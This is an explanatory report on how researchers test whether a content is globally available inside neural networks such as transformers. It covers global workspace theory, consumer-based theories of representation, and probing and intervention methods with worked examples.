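# Measuring global availability in neural networks with probes and causal interventions

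## What global availability is and where a transformer could have it

A content is globally available in a system when many different parts of the system can use it, each for its own purpose. In this report, a *content* is what an internal state is about, such as "France" or "the text is in Spanish", and a *consumer* is anything that takes a state as input and acts on it. The idea of global availability comes from the study of consciousness, where several theories hold that a content must be globally available to be conscious. Researchers now look for it in artificial neural networks, especially large language models.

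Suppose a language model reads a short piece of Spanish prose that never contains the word "Spanish". A user asks for a continuation, and the model produces more Spanish. Information about the language must be somewhere in the network, and at least one consumer, the circuit that picks the next word, must be using it. This is weak evidence that the information is globally available, because such a circuit could keep Spanish words following Spanish words and be useless for every other purpose.

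Testing a model on several tasks that use the same content gives better evidence of global availability than testing it on one, but even a perfect score would prove little by itself. Given a passage in Spanish, for example, a user could ask which language it is in, for a famous author who wrote in that language, for the language's word for "hello", or whether the passage switches to French partway through. The model could answer all of these correctly by using one shared state, or by using a separate circuit for each task that works out the language afresh from the words of the passage. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers have to find an internal state that carries the content and establish which consumers depend on it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) reports an intervention of this kind on Anthropic's model Claude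 Sonnet 4.5, using similar tasks. Replacing the model's internal representation of Spanish with one of French changed some answers and left others unchanged.

### Where the idea comes from

The idea of global availability comes mainly from global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars set out in a 1988 book. Its design came from computing, where Allen Newell and his co-workers had shown that separate programs sharing a "blackboard" could together solve problems that none could solve alone. *Global workspace theory of consciousness* (Baars, 2005) describes the brain as a very large set of specialised processors that mostly run in parallel and independently. A global workspace is a shared channel of limited capacity that broadcasts its contents to many of these processors. Baars compares it to a theatre in which attention lights a spot on the stage and an audience of expert networks, sitting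 in the dark, receives whatever is lit. For example, visual areas identify a face, but remembering it later takes the hippocampus and responding to it emotionally may take the amygdala, so the content has to reach those areas too. Franklin and colleagues built a software agent on the same plan. It arranged new postings for US Navy sailors by e-mail and broadcast the content of each message to many small programs, any of which could respond.

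The clearest definition of "global availability" is in a later paper from the same tradition, *What is consciousness, and could machines have it?* (Dehaene, Lau and Kouider, 2017), which uses the term for C1, the first of its two senses of "conscious". For example, a driver who notices the fuel light can recall it, act on it and speak about it. The second sense, C2, is self-monitoring, as when someone senses that she has just made an error, and the paper treats the two as separable. Everything else is C0, unconscious processing. A digit "4" that flashes too briefly for anyone to notice still speeds up the reading of the word "four", so a brain can process a content's meaning and let it influence behaviour while the content remains globally unavailable. Dehaene, Lau and Kouider placed the deep-learning networks of the day mostly in C0, but Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess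 a conscious global workspace?*, take the experiments on Claude as evidence of C1.

Availability is a property of a content, and a workspace is one mechanism that could produce it. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Butlin, Shiller and colleagues, 2026) lists four conditions for a workspace in the full sense of global workspace theory: specialised modules, a limited-capacity bottleneck, broadcast to all the modules, and selection of new contents that depends on what the workspace already holds. A network could make a content widely usable while meeting only one of these conditions.

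The philosopher Ned Block reached a concept close to C1 in a different way. Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, calls a state access-conscious when its content is poised for use as a premise in reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech. He gives speech the least weight because he wants chimpanzees to qualify as having such states. His main example is blindsight. Some patients with damage to the primary visual cortex report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, yet if an experimenter flashes a line there and insists on a guess, they can say correctly whether it was vertical or horizontal. Information about the line guides the guess, but the patient cannot reason from it or use it unprompted, so Block does not count the guess as access.

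Block adds that access consciousness is system-relative. In his view, a content has it because of "informational relations among modules", and nothing that happens inside one module could be enough. If he is right, researchers cannot establish access by examining a single state in isolation.

In *Availability*, Chalmers (1997) replied to Block with a revised notion, direct availability for global control. A content can be available without being in use. In an experiment by Sperling, people saw nine letters in a square array and could report only three at a time. Chalmers finds it plausible that all nine were available until reporting some of them destroyed the rest. A consumer that does not use a content on one occasion may therefore still be able to use it, so an experimenter has to test it on a task that requires the content. The word "direct" excludes contents that a system can recover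 only with some work. On that reading, a circuit that must infer the language again from the Spanish words does not have "Spanish" available to it, even if it always gets the answer right. Chalmers also doubts that a single module makes all contents available, and expects that many different mechanisms do so.

Thomas Metzinger made availability part of his theory of consciousness in *Being No One* (2003). His *Précis* (2005) describes conscious information as the part of a system's active information that is available at once to many processing capacities, such as deliberately guided attention, cognitive reference (roughly, forming thoughts about something) and the selective control of action. He allows that, even in humans, some contents are available to only some of these capacities. Most simple sensory contents, such as an exact shade of green, are too fine-grained for perceptual memory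 to hold, so a person can attend to the shade and sort objects by it but cannot form a concept of it.

Metzinger places availability under a wider constraint, globality, which requires each conscious content to be part of a single integrated model of the world. A network could make "the text is in Spanish" available to many consumers without having such a model, so an experiment that demonstrates availability does not test for integration.

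These definitions share an outline but differ on which consumers' use of a content counts. Their lists also fit a language model imperfectly, because a model that only produces text speaks and acts by the same means. Other philosophers give consumers a larger role and hold that they determine what a state represents. All the definitions of global availability are functional, meaning that they describe what a content does in a system. Researchers have long disputed how this relates to subjective experience. Block treats experience as a separate property, while Dehaene and Naccache hold that being conscious of something consists entirely in its entry into the workspace.

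### The parts of a transformer

Most large language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the design in a way that makes it easy to follow how information moves through the model. The model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token occupies a *position* in the sequence. At every position the model maintains a vector, or list of numbers, called the *residual stream*, which has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. At first it encodes little more than the token at that position.

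The vector then goes through a stack of *layers*. Each layer contains a set of *attention heads* and an *MLP block*, which is a small network of artificial neurons. All of these components read from the residual stream and add their output to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the starting code and everything the layers below have added. A layer's output stays in the stream unless a later component cancels it by adding its negative. After the last layer, a fixed matrix called the *unembedding* converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model picks its next token from these scores.

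An MLP block works on one position at a time. Only attention heads move information between positions. At position i, a head adds

Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ M xⱼ

to the stream, where xⱼ is the residual stream at position j as it enters the layer. The matrix M is fixed by training and determines what the head takes from a position and in what form it delivers it. Aᵢⱼ is the weight that the head gives to position j, which it computes anew for each input. In models that generate text, Aᵢⱼ is zero whenever j comes after i, so information never moves backwards along the sequence.

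A *direction* is a vector in the residual stream's space that researchers take to represent one content. If there is a direction for Spanish, they can measure how far the stream at a given position extends along it, and increase or decrease that amount without changing the rest of the vector. The idea that contents correspond to directions is a working assumption, but much successful research relies on it.

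### Two routes to later components

Suppose layer 10 adds "Spanish" to the residual stream at the last word of the passage. Components in layer 11 and above can read it at that same position, and it can influence the unembedding's scores for the next word. The model might be able to continue the passage without moving this content to any other position.

The other route runs through attention. The user's question comes after the passage, and the model produces its answer at the end of the question. An attention head in layer 11 or higher can copy "Spanish" from the last word of the passage to the stream at the end of the question, where the layers above that head can use it too. But the model could also reach the same answer if heads carried over features of the individual Spanish words and an MLP block at the end of the question inferred the language from them. In that case, the model would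 not be using the state at the last word of the passage to answer the question, even though that state carries the right content.

Within a single forward pass, information never moves from a higher layer to a lower one. The only loop is through the output, where each token the model produces becomes part of its next input. Dehaene and Naccache count this lack of internal loops among the main differences from the brain, where recurrent loops between regions sustain the workspace, but they add that the succession of layers and tokens may partly compensate for it.

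Each attention head uses only a small part of the stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions. A content can therefore be present where a head takes its input and still have no effect on that head. This is a problem for the argument that everything in the stream is available because all layers share it. Attention also makes experiments harder, because once a head has copied a content to a second position, editing the first position leaves the copy intact.

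### Which content, at which site, for which consumers

Every study of availability has to make three choices, and a good many disagreements over results go back to them.

The first step is to specify the content, which is easy to get slightly wrong. For example, "the text is in Spanish", "this word is Spanish" and "the answer to give is Spanish" are different contents, but they occur together in most prompts, so a direction found by comparing Spanish passages with French ones could represent any of them.

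A test of global availability also has to specify its site, meaning which layers and positions it covers and whether it uses the whole vector or one direction in it. A negative result at one site has little bearing on the others. At layer 5, for example, the content may not have formed yet, or it may already have moved elsewhere. Other architectures have additional sites, such as the recurrent state that Mamba models carry from token to token alongside a residual stream. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) describes a search for broadly usable concepts in both places. The researchers found readable concepts in each, but whether editing them changed the model's answers depended on the task, how they built the edit and where they applied it.

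Consumers may be components or tasks, and a study has to state which it is counting. Five tasks might all depend on a single attention head that copies "Spanish" to the end of the prompt, while one task might draw on dozens of heads and MLP blocks. The study also has to list the consumers it considered, so that readers know how many there were in total. *Breadth* is the number of consumers on that list that respond correctly when an experimenter changes the content. For example, if French replaces Spanish, the correct answer to the question about "hello" is "Bonjour". A gibberish answer would show only that the edit broke something.

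Most of the evidence comes from three techniques. In probing, researchers train a small classifier, the *probe*, to predict a property such as the language of a text from the network's activations, the numbers its components produce during a run. *Ablation* removes a component or a direction during a run to see what stops working. *Activation patching* replaces an activation in one run, the recipient, with the corresponding activation from a run on a different input, the donor, to see whether the output changes as the donor's content would predict.

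A probe is also a consumer, but it is the researcher's tool rather than part of the network. If it recovers "Spanish" from layer 20, the content is *decodable* there, even if no component above layer 20 uses it. Ablation and patching intervene on the network itself, so they give evidence about whether the network uses the content, though a positive result from either can still mislead. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, 2026) gives the example of two modules that exchange messages, one with a record of who holds each object and the other with a record of where each person is. The network correctly answers "Where is the football?" but fails when an experimenter cuts the channel between the modules. This failure would occur if the second module normally received the holder's name and looked up that person's location in its own records, but also if the message already contained the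 answer and the second module only passed it on.

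## Theories that define representation by what its users do

If a probe can recover "Spanish" from a state inside a network, the state carries information about the language of the text. Philosophers of mind have long held that a state can carry such information without representing the language, and many of them explain the difference by how other parts of the system use the state. Their theories mostly concern one representation and one user, so they do not define global availability, but they contain most of what a test of it needs.

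### Why carrying information is not enough

In these debates, one variable carries information about another if knowing the first reduces uncertainty about the second. The usual measure is mutual information,

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y),

where H(X) is the entropy of X, meaning the average uncertainty about its value, and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows Y. Such dependence is very common. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, note that by this standard a person's heart rate represents her excitement. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the example of a map of Toronto, which carries information about the city's streets but also about the type of ink at the factory that printed it. Nobody who navigates by the map relies on the ink.

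Mistakes cause a deeper problem. Suppose a brain state occurs when a person sees a dog and also, in poor light, when she sees a horse. In the second case, she seems to have mistaken a horse for a dog. But the state correlates even better with "a dog, or a horse in poor light". If correlation alone determined content, the state would mean that, and she would have made no mistake. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. The same problem arises with probes, because a state that correlates with "the text is in Spanish" will also correlate with "many of the words end in a vowel".

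Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply the problem to the "Platonic representation hypothesis", which says that large models of different kinds converge on similar representations because they all approximate one underlying reality. The evidence for it comes from checking whether two models encode the same pairs of inputs as similar. Landau and Keren reply that two models could agree on which inputs are similar even if nothing determined what their states are about. They also cite Gröger and colleagues, who showed that larger models create more opportunities for chance correlations and found that many of the reported similarities disappeared after correcting for this.

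### Two accounts that start from use

In *Biosemantics* (1989), Ruth Millikan explains a representation's content in terms of its consumer, the system that uses it. Her theory is a form of teleosemantics, the view that content depends on biological function. Roughly, a representation means whatever has to be true for the consumer's response to do what it evolved to do.

*Teleosemantics*, a chapter by David Papineau, uses the example of vervet monkeys, which run into trees when they hear a leopard alarm, look up at an eagle alarm and look down at a snake alarm. The monkey that calls is the producer, and those that respond are the consumers. Looking up helps a monkey survive if there is an eagle overhead, so the call that prompts it means that there is an eagle. If the monkeys also gave this call whenever a stork flew over, it would correlate with "eagle or stork" but still mean "eagle", because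 looking up at storks has never helped a monkey survive. A theory based on correlation alone has trouble recognising that the calls at storks would be false alarms.

Nicholas Shea gives a larger role to the relation between a state and the world. He holds that representations are internal states with an exploitable relation to the world, such as a correlation or the kind of correspondence a map has with a city. These states interact in internal processes that help the system perform a task function. A behaviour counts as a task function if it is robust and selection or learning has stabilised it.

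Shea gives the example of a squirrel that reaches a bird feeder from many starting points and despite changes in its surroundings. Suppose the food has reinforced this behaviour, so that reaching the feeder is a task function. If one internal state correlates with the feeder's position and another with the squirrel's own, a process that combines them can select the next move. This explains the squirrel's success on every route, whereas a description of its muscles and neurons would differ from one route to the next. The first state represents the feeder's position because its correlation with that position helps explain why the squirrel gets there.

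Before he developed this account, Shea argued in *Consumers need information* (2007) that Millikan's theory needs a condition on the input side. The objection goes back to Peter Godfrey-Smith. People often explain success by true representation, for example that a monkey escaped because the alarm was true. But if "the alarm was true" means only that conditions were right for looking up to work, the explanation is only that looking up worked because conditions were right for it to work. Shea therefore required that a representation also carry correlational information about its content. Millikan replied that a different, more local kind of natural information feeds simple representational systems, and that truth can explain success without any mention of information.

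Researchers studying neural networks need the input condition, whoever is right about monkeys. An experimenter can add an artificial vector to the residual stream and tune it until the model behaves as if it were reading Spanish. Later components would then respond correctly to a state that the model might never produce when it reads Spanish. To show that the content is the model's own, the experimenter also needs evidence that the state occurs when the model reads Spanish.

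Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, divides the principles used in theories of content into information principles, which concern what brings a state about, and use principles, which concern what the state brings about. In his view, information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as addition or democracy, while use handles abstract concepts better but often leaves their content indeterminate. Theories therefore increasingly combine the two. Chalmers applies the same division to research methods, classing probing as based on information and causal tracing, a form of activation patching, as based almost wholly on use.

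### Harding's criteria for neural networks

The most detailed attempt to turn these ideas into measurements is by the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, considers a system S that performs a task D, where D is a set of inputs with a measure of how good each output is. She divides the network at some point. The part below it turns an input s into an activation h(s), and the part above turns h(s) into an output. The activations for all the inputs in D form a pattern, h(D), and this pattern represents a property Z if it meets three criteria:

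- Information: h(D) bears information about Z.
- Use: S uses the information that h(D) bears about Z to perform D.
- Misrepresentation: h(s) could, at least in principle, get Z wrong for some input s in D.

Harding regards these as building blocks that different theories can share, rather than as necessary and sufficient conditions. She gives each one an experimental counterpart.

The information criterion holds if a researcher can find a successful probe for Z, meaning one whose average loss on new inputs is below a threshold. The loss is cross-entropy, which penalises a probe for giving the true label a low probability. The expected loss L cannot be smaller than H(Z | h), the uncertainty about Z that remains for someone who knows the activation. It follows that

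I(Z; h) ≥ H(Z) − L,

so a low loss guarantees a certain amount of information.

To test for use, the researcher performs an *ablate* intervention, which must make the predictions of successful probes for Z less certain while leaving those of probes for other properties nearly unchanged. S uses the information about Z when processing input s if this intervention makes its output on s worse.

The requirement about other properties guards against false positives. Suppose the language model BERT has to fill the gap in "The man with the children … at us" and correctly gives "waves" a higher probability than "wave". A researcher removes information about whether the nouns are singular or plural from an activation, and the difference disappears. This could mean that BERT was using that information, or that the edit also scrambled what the activation encodes about the sentence's grammatical structure.

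To test for misrepresentation, the researcher makes a *correct* intervention, which moves the probes' predictions for Z closer to the truth and again leaves other properties unchanged. If the output improves, h(s) was misrepresenting Z. In Harding's example, BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If that caused the error, changing the state to represent "waltzes" as a noun should raise the probability that BERT assigns to "grammatical".

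The main difficulty is choosing the probes. Harding's definitions refer to every successful probe that could plausibly stand in for the way the upper part of the network decodes the property Z, and she says that deciding which probes qualify is an open problem. If the upper part decodes Z in a way that none of the chosen probes captures, an intervention can satisfy all of them and still miss what the network uses.

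Yetman objects that Harding's criteria tie representation to a single task. A map of Toronto helps its owner get from Union Station to the Eaton Centre, but also between any two other points in the city, and a good account of representation should explain this generality. Yetman's account therefore refers to behaviour related to a feature in general. A state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit this information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a mechanistic role in that behaviour.

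Yetman also rejects the misrepresentation criterion. Harding wants misrepresentation to explain failure. But a person who consistently holds an accurate map the wrong way round will get lost, while a driver who keeps to the highways will do well with a map that is right only about highways.

The criticism that Harding's criteria lack generality is fair if they are read as an account of representation in general, but she did not intend them that way. Naming the task helps in measuring availability, because a researcher can apply the use criterion to the same state on one task after another and count the tasks on which it holds. A criterion based on "robust behaviour related to the feature" groups all the tasks together, so it does not provide this count.

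Pohl, Walker and colleagues, including Ned Block, present a similar framework for neuroscience in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2026). They distinguish four relations between a neural response r, the feature s that it may represent, other features n, and downstream effects. In their example, a person looks at an apple and decides whether to eat it, and s is the apple's ripeness.

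| Relation | What it means in the example | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | An observer can infer ripeness from the response | I(s; r) / H(s) |
| Specificity | The response varies mostly because ripeness does | I(s; r) / H(r) |
| Invariance | Among equally ripe apples, the response does not depend on colour | 1 − I(n; r \| s) / H(r \| s) |
| Functionality | The decision to eat draws on the response | Evidence about causes, ideally from an intervention |

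The first three relations concern information, while functionality concerns use. No measure of statistical dependence can establish functionality by itself. For example, activity might spread from the response into a neighbouring brain area that has no role in the decision. That area would carry information about both the ripeness and the decision without influencing what the person does.

Changing the response directly gives better evidence. Salzman, Britten and Newsome stimulated neurons in monkeys' visual area MT that prefer one direction of motion, and the monkeys' reports of what they saw shifted towards that direction. This shift is evidence of what the neurons represent because it matches the content they supposedly carry. A drop in accuracy alone would have shown only that the neurons matter to the task.

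### Whether training can supply a function

Language models did not evolve, so a theory that derives functions only from natural selection gives their states no content. Donald Davidson's "Swampman" thought experiment raises the same issue. Lightning strikes a swamp and creates an exact duplicate of a human being. The duplicate behaves like the original but has no evolutionary history, so classical teleosemantics implies that its internal states represent nothing. As Landau and Keren explain, Shea accepts this for the moment of its creation but holds that its states can acquire content as it learns from feedback. Other teleosemantic theories also leave room for learning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, their proponents generally take a thing's function to be what it was selected for, whether by natural selection or by some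 other natural process of selection.

Training repeatedly adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors. As with selection, a component therefore has its present form partly because of what earlier versions of it contributed to performance. Millikan also requires that the producer and consumer of a representation have evolved together, as *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* describes. Training does something similar by adjusting the layers that write a state and the layers that read it at the same time. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) surveys the leading naturalistic theories of representation and argues that large language models meet many of their criteria.

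It is harder to say which functions training has supplied. Engineers write down the objective they optimise, which Harding counts as an advantage over biology. But a language model goes through several stages of training with different objectives, and people then use it for tasks nobody trained it on. It can also learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, and Harding leaves open whether such learning can stabilise a function.

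A test of availability can avoid some of these questions when the consumer is a task, because the task provides a standard for correct responses. For example, the right answer to "What is this language's word for 'hello'?" does not depend on the model's history. An individual attention head has no such answer to look up, so a claim about its correct output depends on a hypothesis about what the head is for.

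### From one consumer to many

On all of these accounts, a state needs only one consumer to represent something. If vervets' only response to an eagle alarm were to look up, the call would still mean "eagle". Global availability requires many consumers that all treat the state as having the same content. If one part of a network treated a state as "Spanish" and another treated it as "informal writing", the state would have two consumers, but each content would have only one.

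Harding's framework already defines the operation needed to test this, a *modify* intervention that sets a property to any chosen value, whether or not it is the true one. Yetman quotes the philosopher Rosa Cao, who writes that behaviour downstream should then change "in intelligible ways relating to the putative content".

Let K be a stated set of consumers, and suppose that a content has the value v in a certain run. Each consumer k also has other inputs, cₖ. Before the experiment, the researcher works out Rₖ(v, cₖ), the output that v requires of k given those other inputs, and does the same for a different value, v′. The researcher then changes the content from v to v′, leaves everything else alone and records the new output, yₖ. Consumer k passes if

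yₖ = Rₖ(v′, cₖ),

and breadth is the share of consumers in K that pass:

B = (number of consumers in K that pass) / (number of consumers in K).

A pass is informative only if k gave the correct output before the change and v′ requires a different output from v. In effect, the researcher makes the network misrepresent its input and checks whether all the consumers go wrong in the same way.

Suppose a travel agency's network has an internal state that holds a customer's destination. It is noon in London on a day in January. A clock module receives the time in London and outputs the local time at the destination. A converter receives a fee of 100 euros and the day's exchange rates, and outputs the fee in local currency. A packing module receives the day's weather forecasts and recommends one item. The correct outputs, with invented exchange rates and weather, are as follows.

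| Destination | Clock | Converter | Packing module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lisbon | 12:00 | 100 euros | sunglasses |
| Tokyo | 21:00 | 16,000 yen | umbrella |
| London | 12:00 | 85 pounds | umbrella |
| Helsinki | 14:00 | 100 euros | boots |

The customer is going to Lisbon, and an experimenter changes the state to Tokyo. The clock now gives 21:00 and the converter gives 16,000 yen, but the packing module still recommends sunglasses, so breadth is 2/3. A switch to boots would also have counted as a failure, even though the module would have reacted to the change. The unchanged recommendation does not prove that the packing module doesn't use the destination, because the module may be reading Lisbon from another copy elsewhere in the network.

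Consumer-based theories allow two modules to use the same state but give it different contents. The clock needs only a time zone and the converter only a currency, so by Millikan's reasoning the same state might mean "London time" to the clock and "uses the euro" to the converter. Testing with London and Helsinki helps with this problem. Changing Lisbon to London should alter the converter's output but not the clock's, and changing it to Helsinki should alter the clock's output but not the converter's. If the modules' outputs match the table for every city, a single hypothesis, that the state holds the destination, predicts them all.

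Another possible explanation for these results is that the state holds a time zone, a currency and a weather region side by side, and the edit replaced all three. This is one reason to change as little of the state as possible. Varying the other inputs also helps. If the time in London moves forward an hour, a clock that combines it with the destination should show 22:00 for Tokyo, whereas a clock that only passed on a ready-made answer would still show 21:00.

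An experiment by Meng and colleagues, which Chalmers discusses, gives a real example of mixed results. They edited the weights of the language model GPT-J so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The breadth test changes a state during a run instead of the weights, but the same reasoning applies. The edited model generated text stating that the tower was in Rome and advising people who wanted to see it to fly there, but it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". On these three tasks, the edited content has a breadth of 2/3. Adding ten more questions about how to travel to the tower might raise this figure without showing that the content had reached any new kind of use, so a breadth figure means little without the list of tasks.

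### Three ambiguities in "many consumers can use it"

Studies that seem to measure the same thing may differ in what they count as the user of a representation. Baker and colleagues define the user as the process or entity that receives the representation and performs the task in question. It could be a whole animal finding its way through a maze, a brain area that recognises individual faces, or even a scientist outside the system. An experiment that asks a language model several questions treats the whole model as the user and varies the task. In global workspace theory, however, the users are components, because information is broadcast to many specialised processors. Success on many tasks supports the theory's claim only if there is also evidence that the tasks depend on different components. Studying the components directly is also difficult, since researchers seldom know a component's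 job well enough to say what its output should be.

The word "can" is also ambiguous. Baker and colleagues describe three ways of thinking about representations: as states that carry information, states that a system could use, and states that it does use. Usability depends partly on format. The signals that leave the retina carry information about which object a person is looking at, but the brain has to process them further before a simple decoder could extract it. Usability also depends on connections, because a state in one brain area is of no use to another area that it cannot influence. At a neuroscience conference in 2024, the researchers informally asked visitors to their poster which of the three ideas they used when thinking about representations and which they used in their publications. Some used a weaker idea in print than in their thinking, and none used a stronger one.

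Global availability depends on what consumers could do with a content. A reasonable standard for "could" is that an existing consumer, without further training, would use the content if its task called for it. Someone who has memorised a foreign phrase by its sound could use its meaning if she learned the language, and a sufficiently powerful decoder could name objects from retinal signals, but neither possibility makes the content available now.

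Finally, breadth measured across separate runs does not show whether several consumers used a content in the same run. Suppose the travel agency's network has a switch that sends the destination only to the module that the customer's request requires. In three separate runs, each module could pass the test, for a breadth of 3/3, even though no more than one module received the destination in any run. This may be enough for availability as Chalmers defined it in 1997, since each module could have used the content, but it is not a broadcast in the sense of global workspace theory. To detect a broadcast, researchers have to follow several consumers within the same run.

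Even when the runs are separate, the order of the prompt matters. If a passage comes before the question, a text-generating transformer processes the passage without any information from the question, so the states at the passage's positions are the same whatever the question is. An experimenter can make the same change to one of these states and then ask several questions, each of which tests the same state. If the question comes first, the model may process the passage differently each time. Pohl and colleagues suggest that brains may represent a feature only when the task makes it relevant, and a language model could do the same. It could then form a separate state for each question, each with its own consumer, and answer every question correctly even though no state was available to more than one consumer.

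## Decoding: what a probe shows and leaves open

Before an experimenter can replace "Spanish" with "French" inside a network, she has to find a state that encodes "Spanish". Most searches start with a linear probe, one of the simplest classifiers.

### How a linear probe works

Suppose a researcher has 10,000 short passages, half in Spanish and half in French. She runs the model on each passage and stores the residual stream at one site, such as the last token at layer 20. This gives her a vector h of perhaps 4,096 numbers per passage, which she labels 1 for Spanish or 0 for French. She sets 2,000 passages aside and uses the rest to choose a list of weights w and a single number b, the bias, so that

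p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

comes out close to 1 for Spanish and close to 0 for French. The term w · h multiplies each number in h by its weight and adds up the results. The network's own weights stay fixed throughout. Finally, she counts how often the probe is right about the 2,000 passages it has not seen.

The probe has to be tested on new passages because a flat boundary in 4,096 dimensions can separate almost any 4,000 points perfectly, even if their labels are random. Success on a training set of that size is therefore not evidence that the probe has found a real pattern. The new passages also have to break up accidental pairings in the training set. If all the Spanish passages are about football and all the French ones about cooking, the probe may have learned the topic rather than the language.

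A property is *linearly decodable* at a site if a probe of this kind predicts it well on new inputs. Linearity matters because, apart from a normalisation step, a neuron in an MLP block computes a weighted sum of the residual stream, adds a bias and applies a fixed non-linear function. A neuron with the weights w could therefore pick up the property in one step, and an attention head could do much the same with its matrix. If only a large classifier can extract a property, later components would need further computation to recover it, so it would not be directly available in Chalmers's sense. But linear decodability shows only that a neuron with the right weights could read the property, not that the network contains such a neuron.

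### A property that nothing reads

Suppose a network's hidden state is two numbers, h = (x, z), each independently +1 or −1, and its output is 3x. A probe for z with weights (0, 1) and bias 0 is right on every input. Yet flipping z does not change the output, because the network's output weights are (3, 0). More data or a stricter test of the probe would not reveal that the output does not depend on z, since neither involves the output weights.

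Suppose x and z are equal on every input the researcher collects. The output then predicts z perfectly too, so she sees a state that carries z and behaviour that varies with z. To discover that the network uses only x, she has to create a state in which x and z differ.

A transformer can easily carry information that no later component uses. A layer's output normally stays in the residual stream, so information can remain decodable long after the last component that used it.

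### How much the probe does by itself

A probe's accuracy may also reflect what the probe has learned rather than what the network encodes. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied this problem in ELMo, a language model from 2018. Their probes assigned each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags, such as "singular noun". For comparison, they devised a *control task* in which each word in the vocabulary has a random tag that stays the same in every sentence, so "dog" might always be tagged as a preposition. Because the tags are random, a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

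| Probe | Source of the activations | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | ELMo, first layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Linear | ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Linear | Untrained layers on ELMo's word vectors | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

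On the first layer, the large MLP probe beats the linear one by only 0.1 points on the real tags but by more than 21 points on the random ones. Its high accuracy is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo. In the last row, a network whose layers have random weights scores almost as well as ELMo's second layer, but the difference in selectivity suggests that probes on the untrained network rely more on recognising individual words. The similar accuracy therefore may not mean that training those layers taught ELMo almost nothing about parts of speech.

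Others soon criticised the design of control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task makes a word like "love" always a noun or always a verb, which is unlike real language and rewards pure memorisation. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations, so a probe that needs a lot of data or a complicated rule scores worse. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a method that uses a learned prompt in place of a classifier reached 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By this measure it looked like the least selective method compared, although the study's other tests suggested the opposite. Selectivity remains a standard check, and the November 2026 survey *Understanding AI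 from the Inside* still presents it as the way to tell whether a representation encodes a property.

None of these refinements helps with the two-number network. There, z really is in the state, and the probe deserves its perfect score.

### Training networks that have no use for a property

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested directly whether a probe can decode information that a network does not need for its task. They trained networks to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained some of the networks on 69,652 pairs, selected from a large dataset, in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense never varied in these pairs, so it could not help with the task. They trained other networks on the same number of pairs with mixed tenses, then probed both groups for tense on new sentences in which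 it did vary.

In one of the designs, the probe identified the tense 82.8% of the time in the network that did not need tense for its task and 82.9% of the time in the network that did. Guessing would give 50%. The results were similar when the probe identified whether the subject or the object of a sentence was singular or plural.

Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had been trained earlier on other text. When the researchers started from random vectors instead, the two scores fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still above chance and still almost equal.

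The result was even clearer in an artificial task, where the sentences were strings of the letters a and b, and one string implied another if both began with the same letter. The researchers inserted a c into a random half of the strings. The c had no bearing on the answer, yet a probe identified which strings contained it with accuracy well above chance. Networks with smaller hidden states retained less information about the c and did the task equally well, which suggests that networks keep irrelevant information partly because they have room for it.

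These were small networks that each learned a single task. A large language model learns to predict text of every kind, so tense and the language of a passage are probably useful to it in many contexts. Decodable content is therefore less likely to go completely unused in a large language model. But a probe can have the same accuracy whether zero, one or fifty consumers can use the content.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) patched hidden states from a model's written-out reasoning into other runs and trained probes to predict which patches would succeed. The labels record an effect of the state, so these probes come closer to measuring use than probes trained to predict properties of the text. Patches from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could have done well just by detecting how early a state occurred. To rule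 this out, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes did better in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B on a scale (AUROC) where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The states therefore contained information beyond their position about whether a patch would work, but the researchers had to run the patches to get the labels.

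### Why a failed probe is also weak evidence

Ravichander and colleagues suggest that a negative result can be more meaningful than a positive one. This is reasonable, because no component can use information that its input lacks. But it is hard to show that the information is missing. Harding's inequality gives a guarantee only when a probe's loss is low, because if the loss is high, another probe might still do better.

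For instance, the network may use a non-linear code. Suppose the state is two numbers, each +1 or −1, and the property is whether they are equal. The property holds at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and fails at the other two points. A straight line can classify at most three of the four points correctly, but a small MLP block can compute the property exactly.

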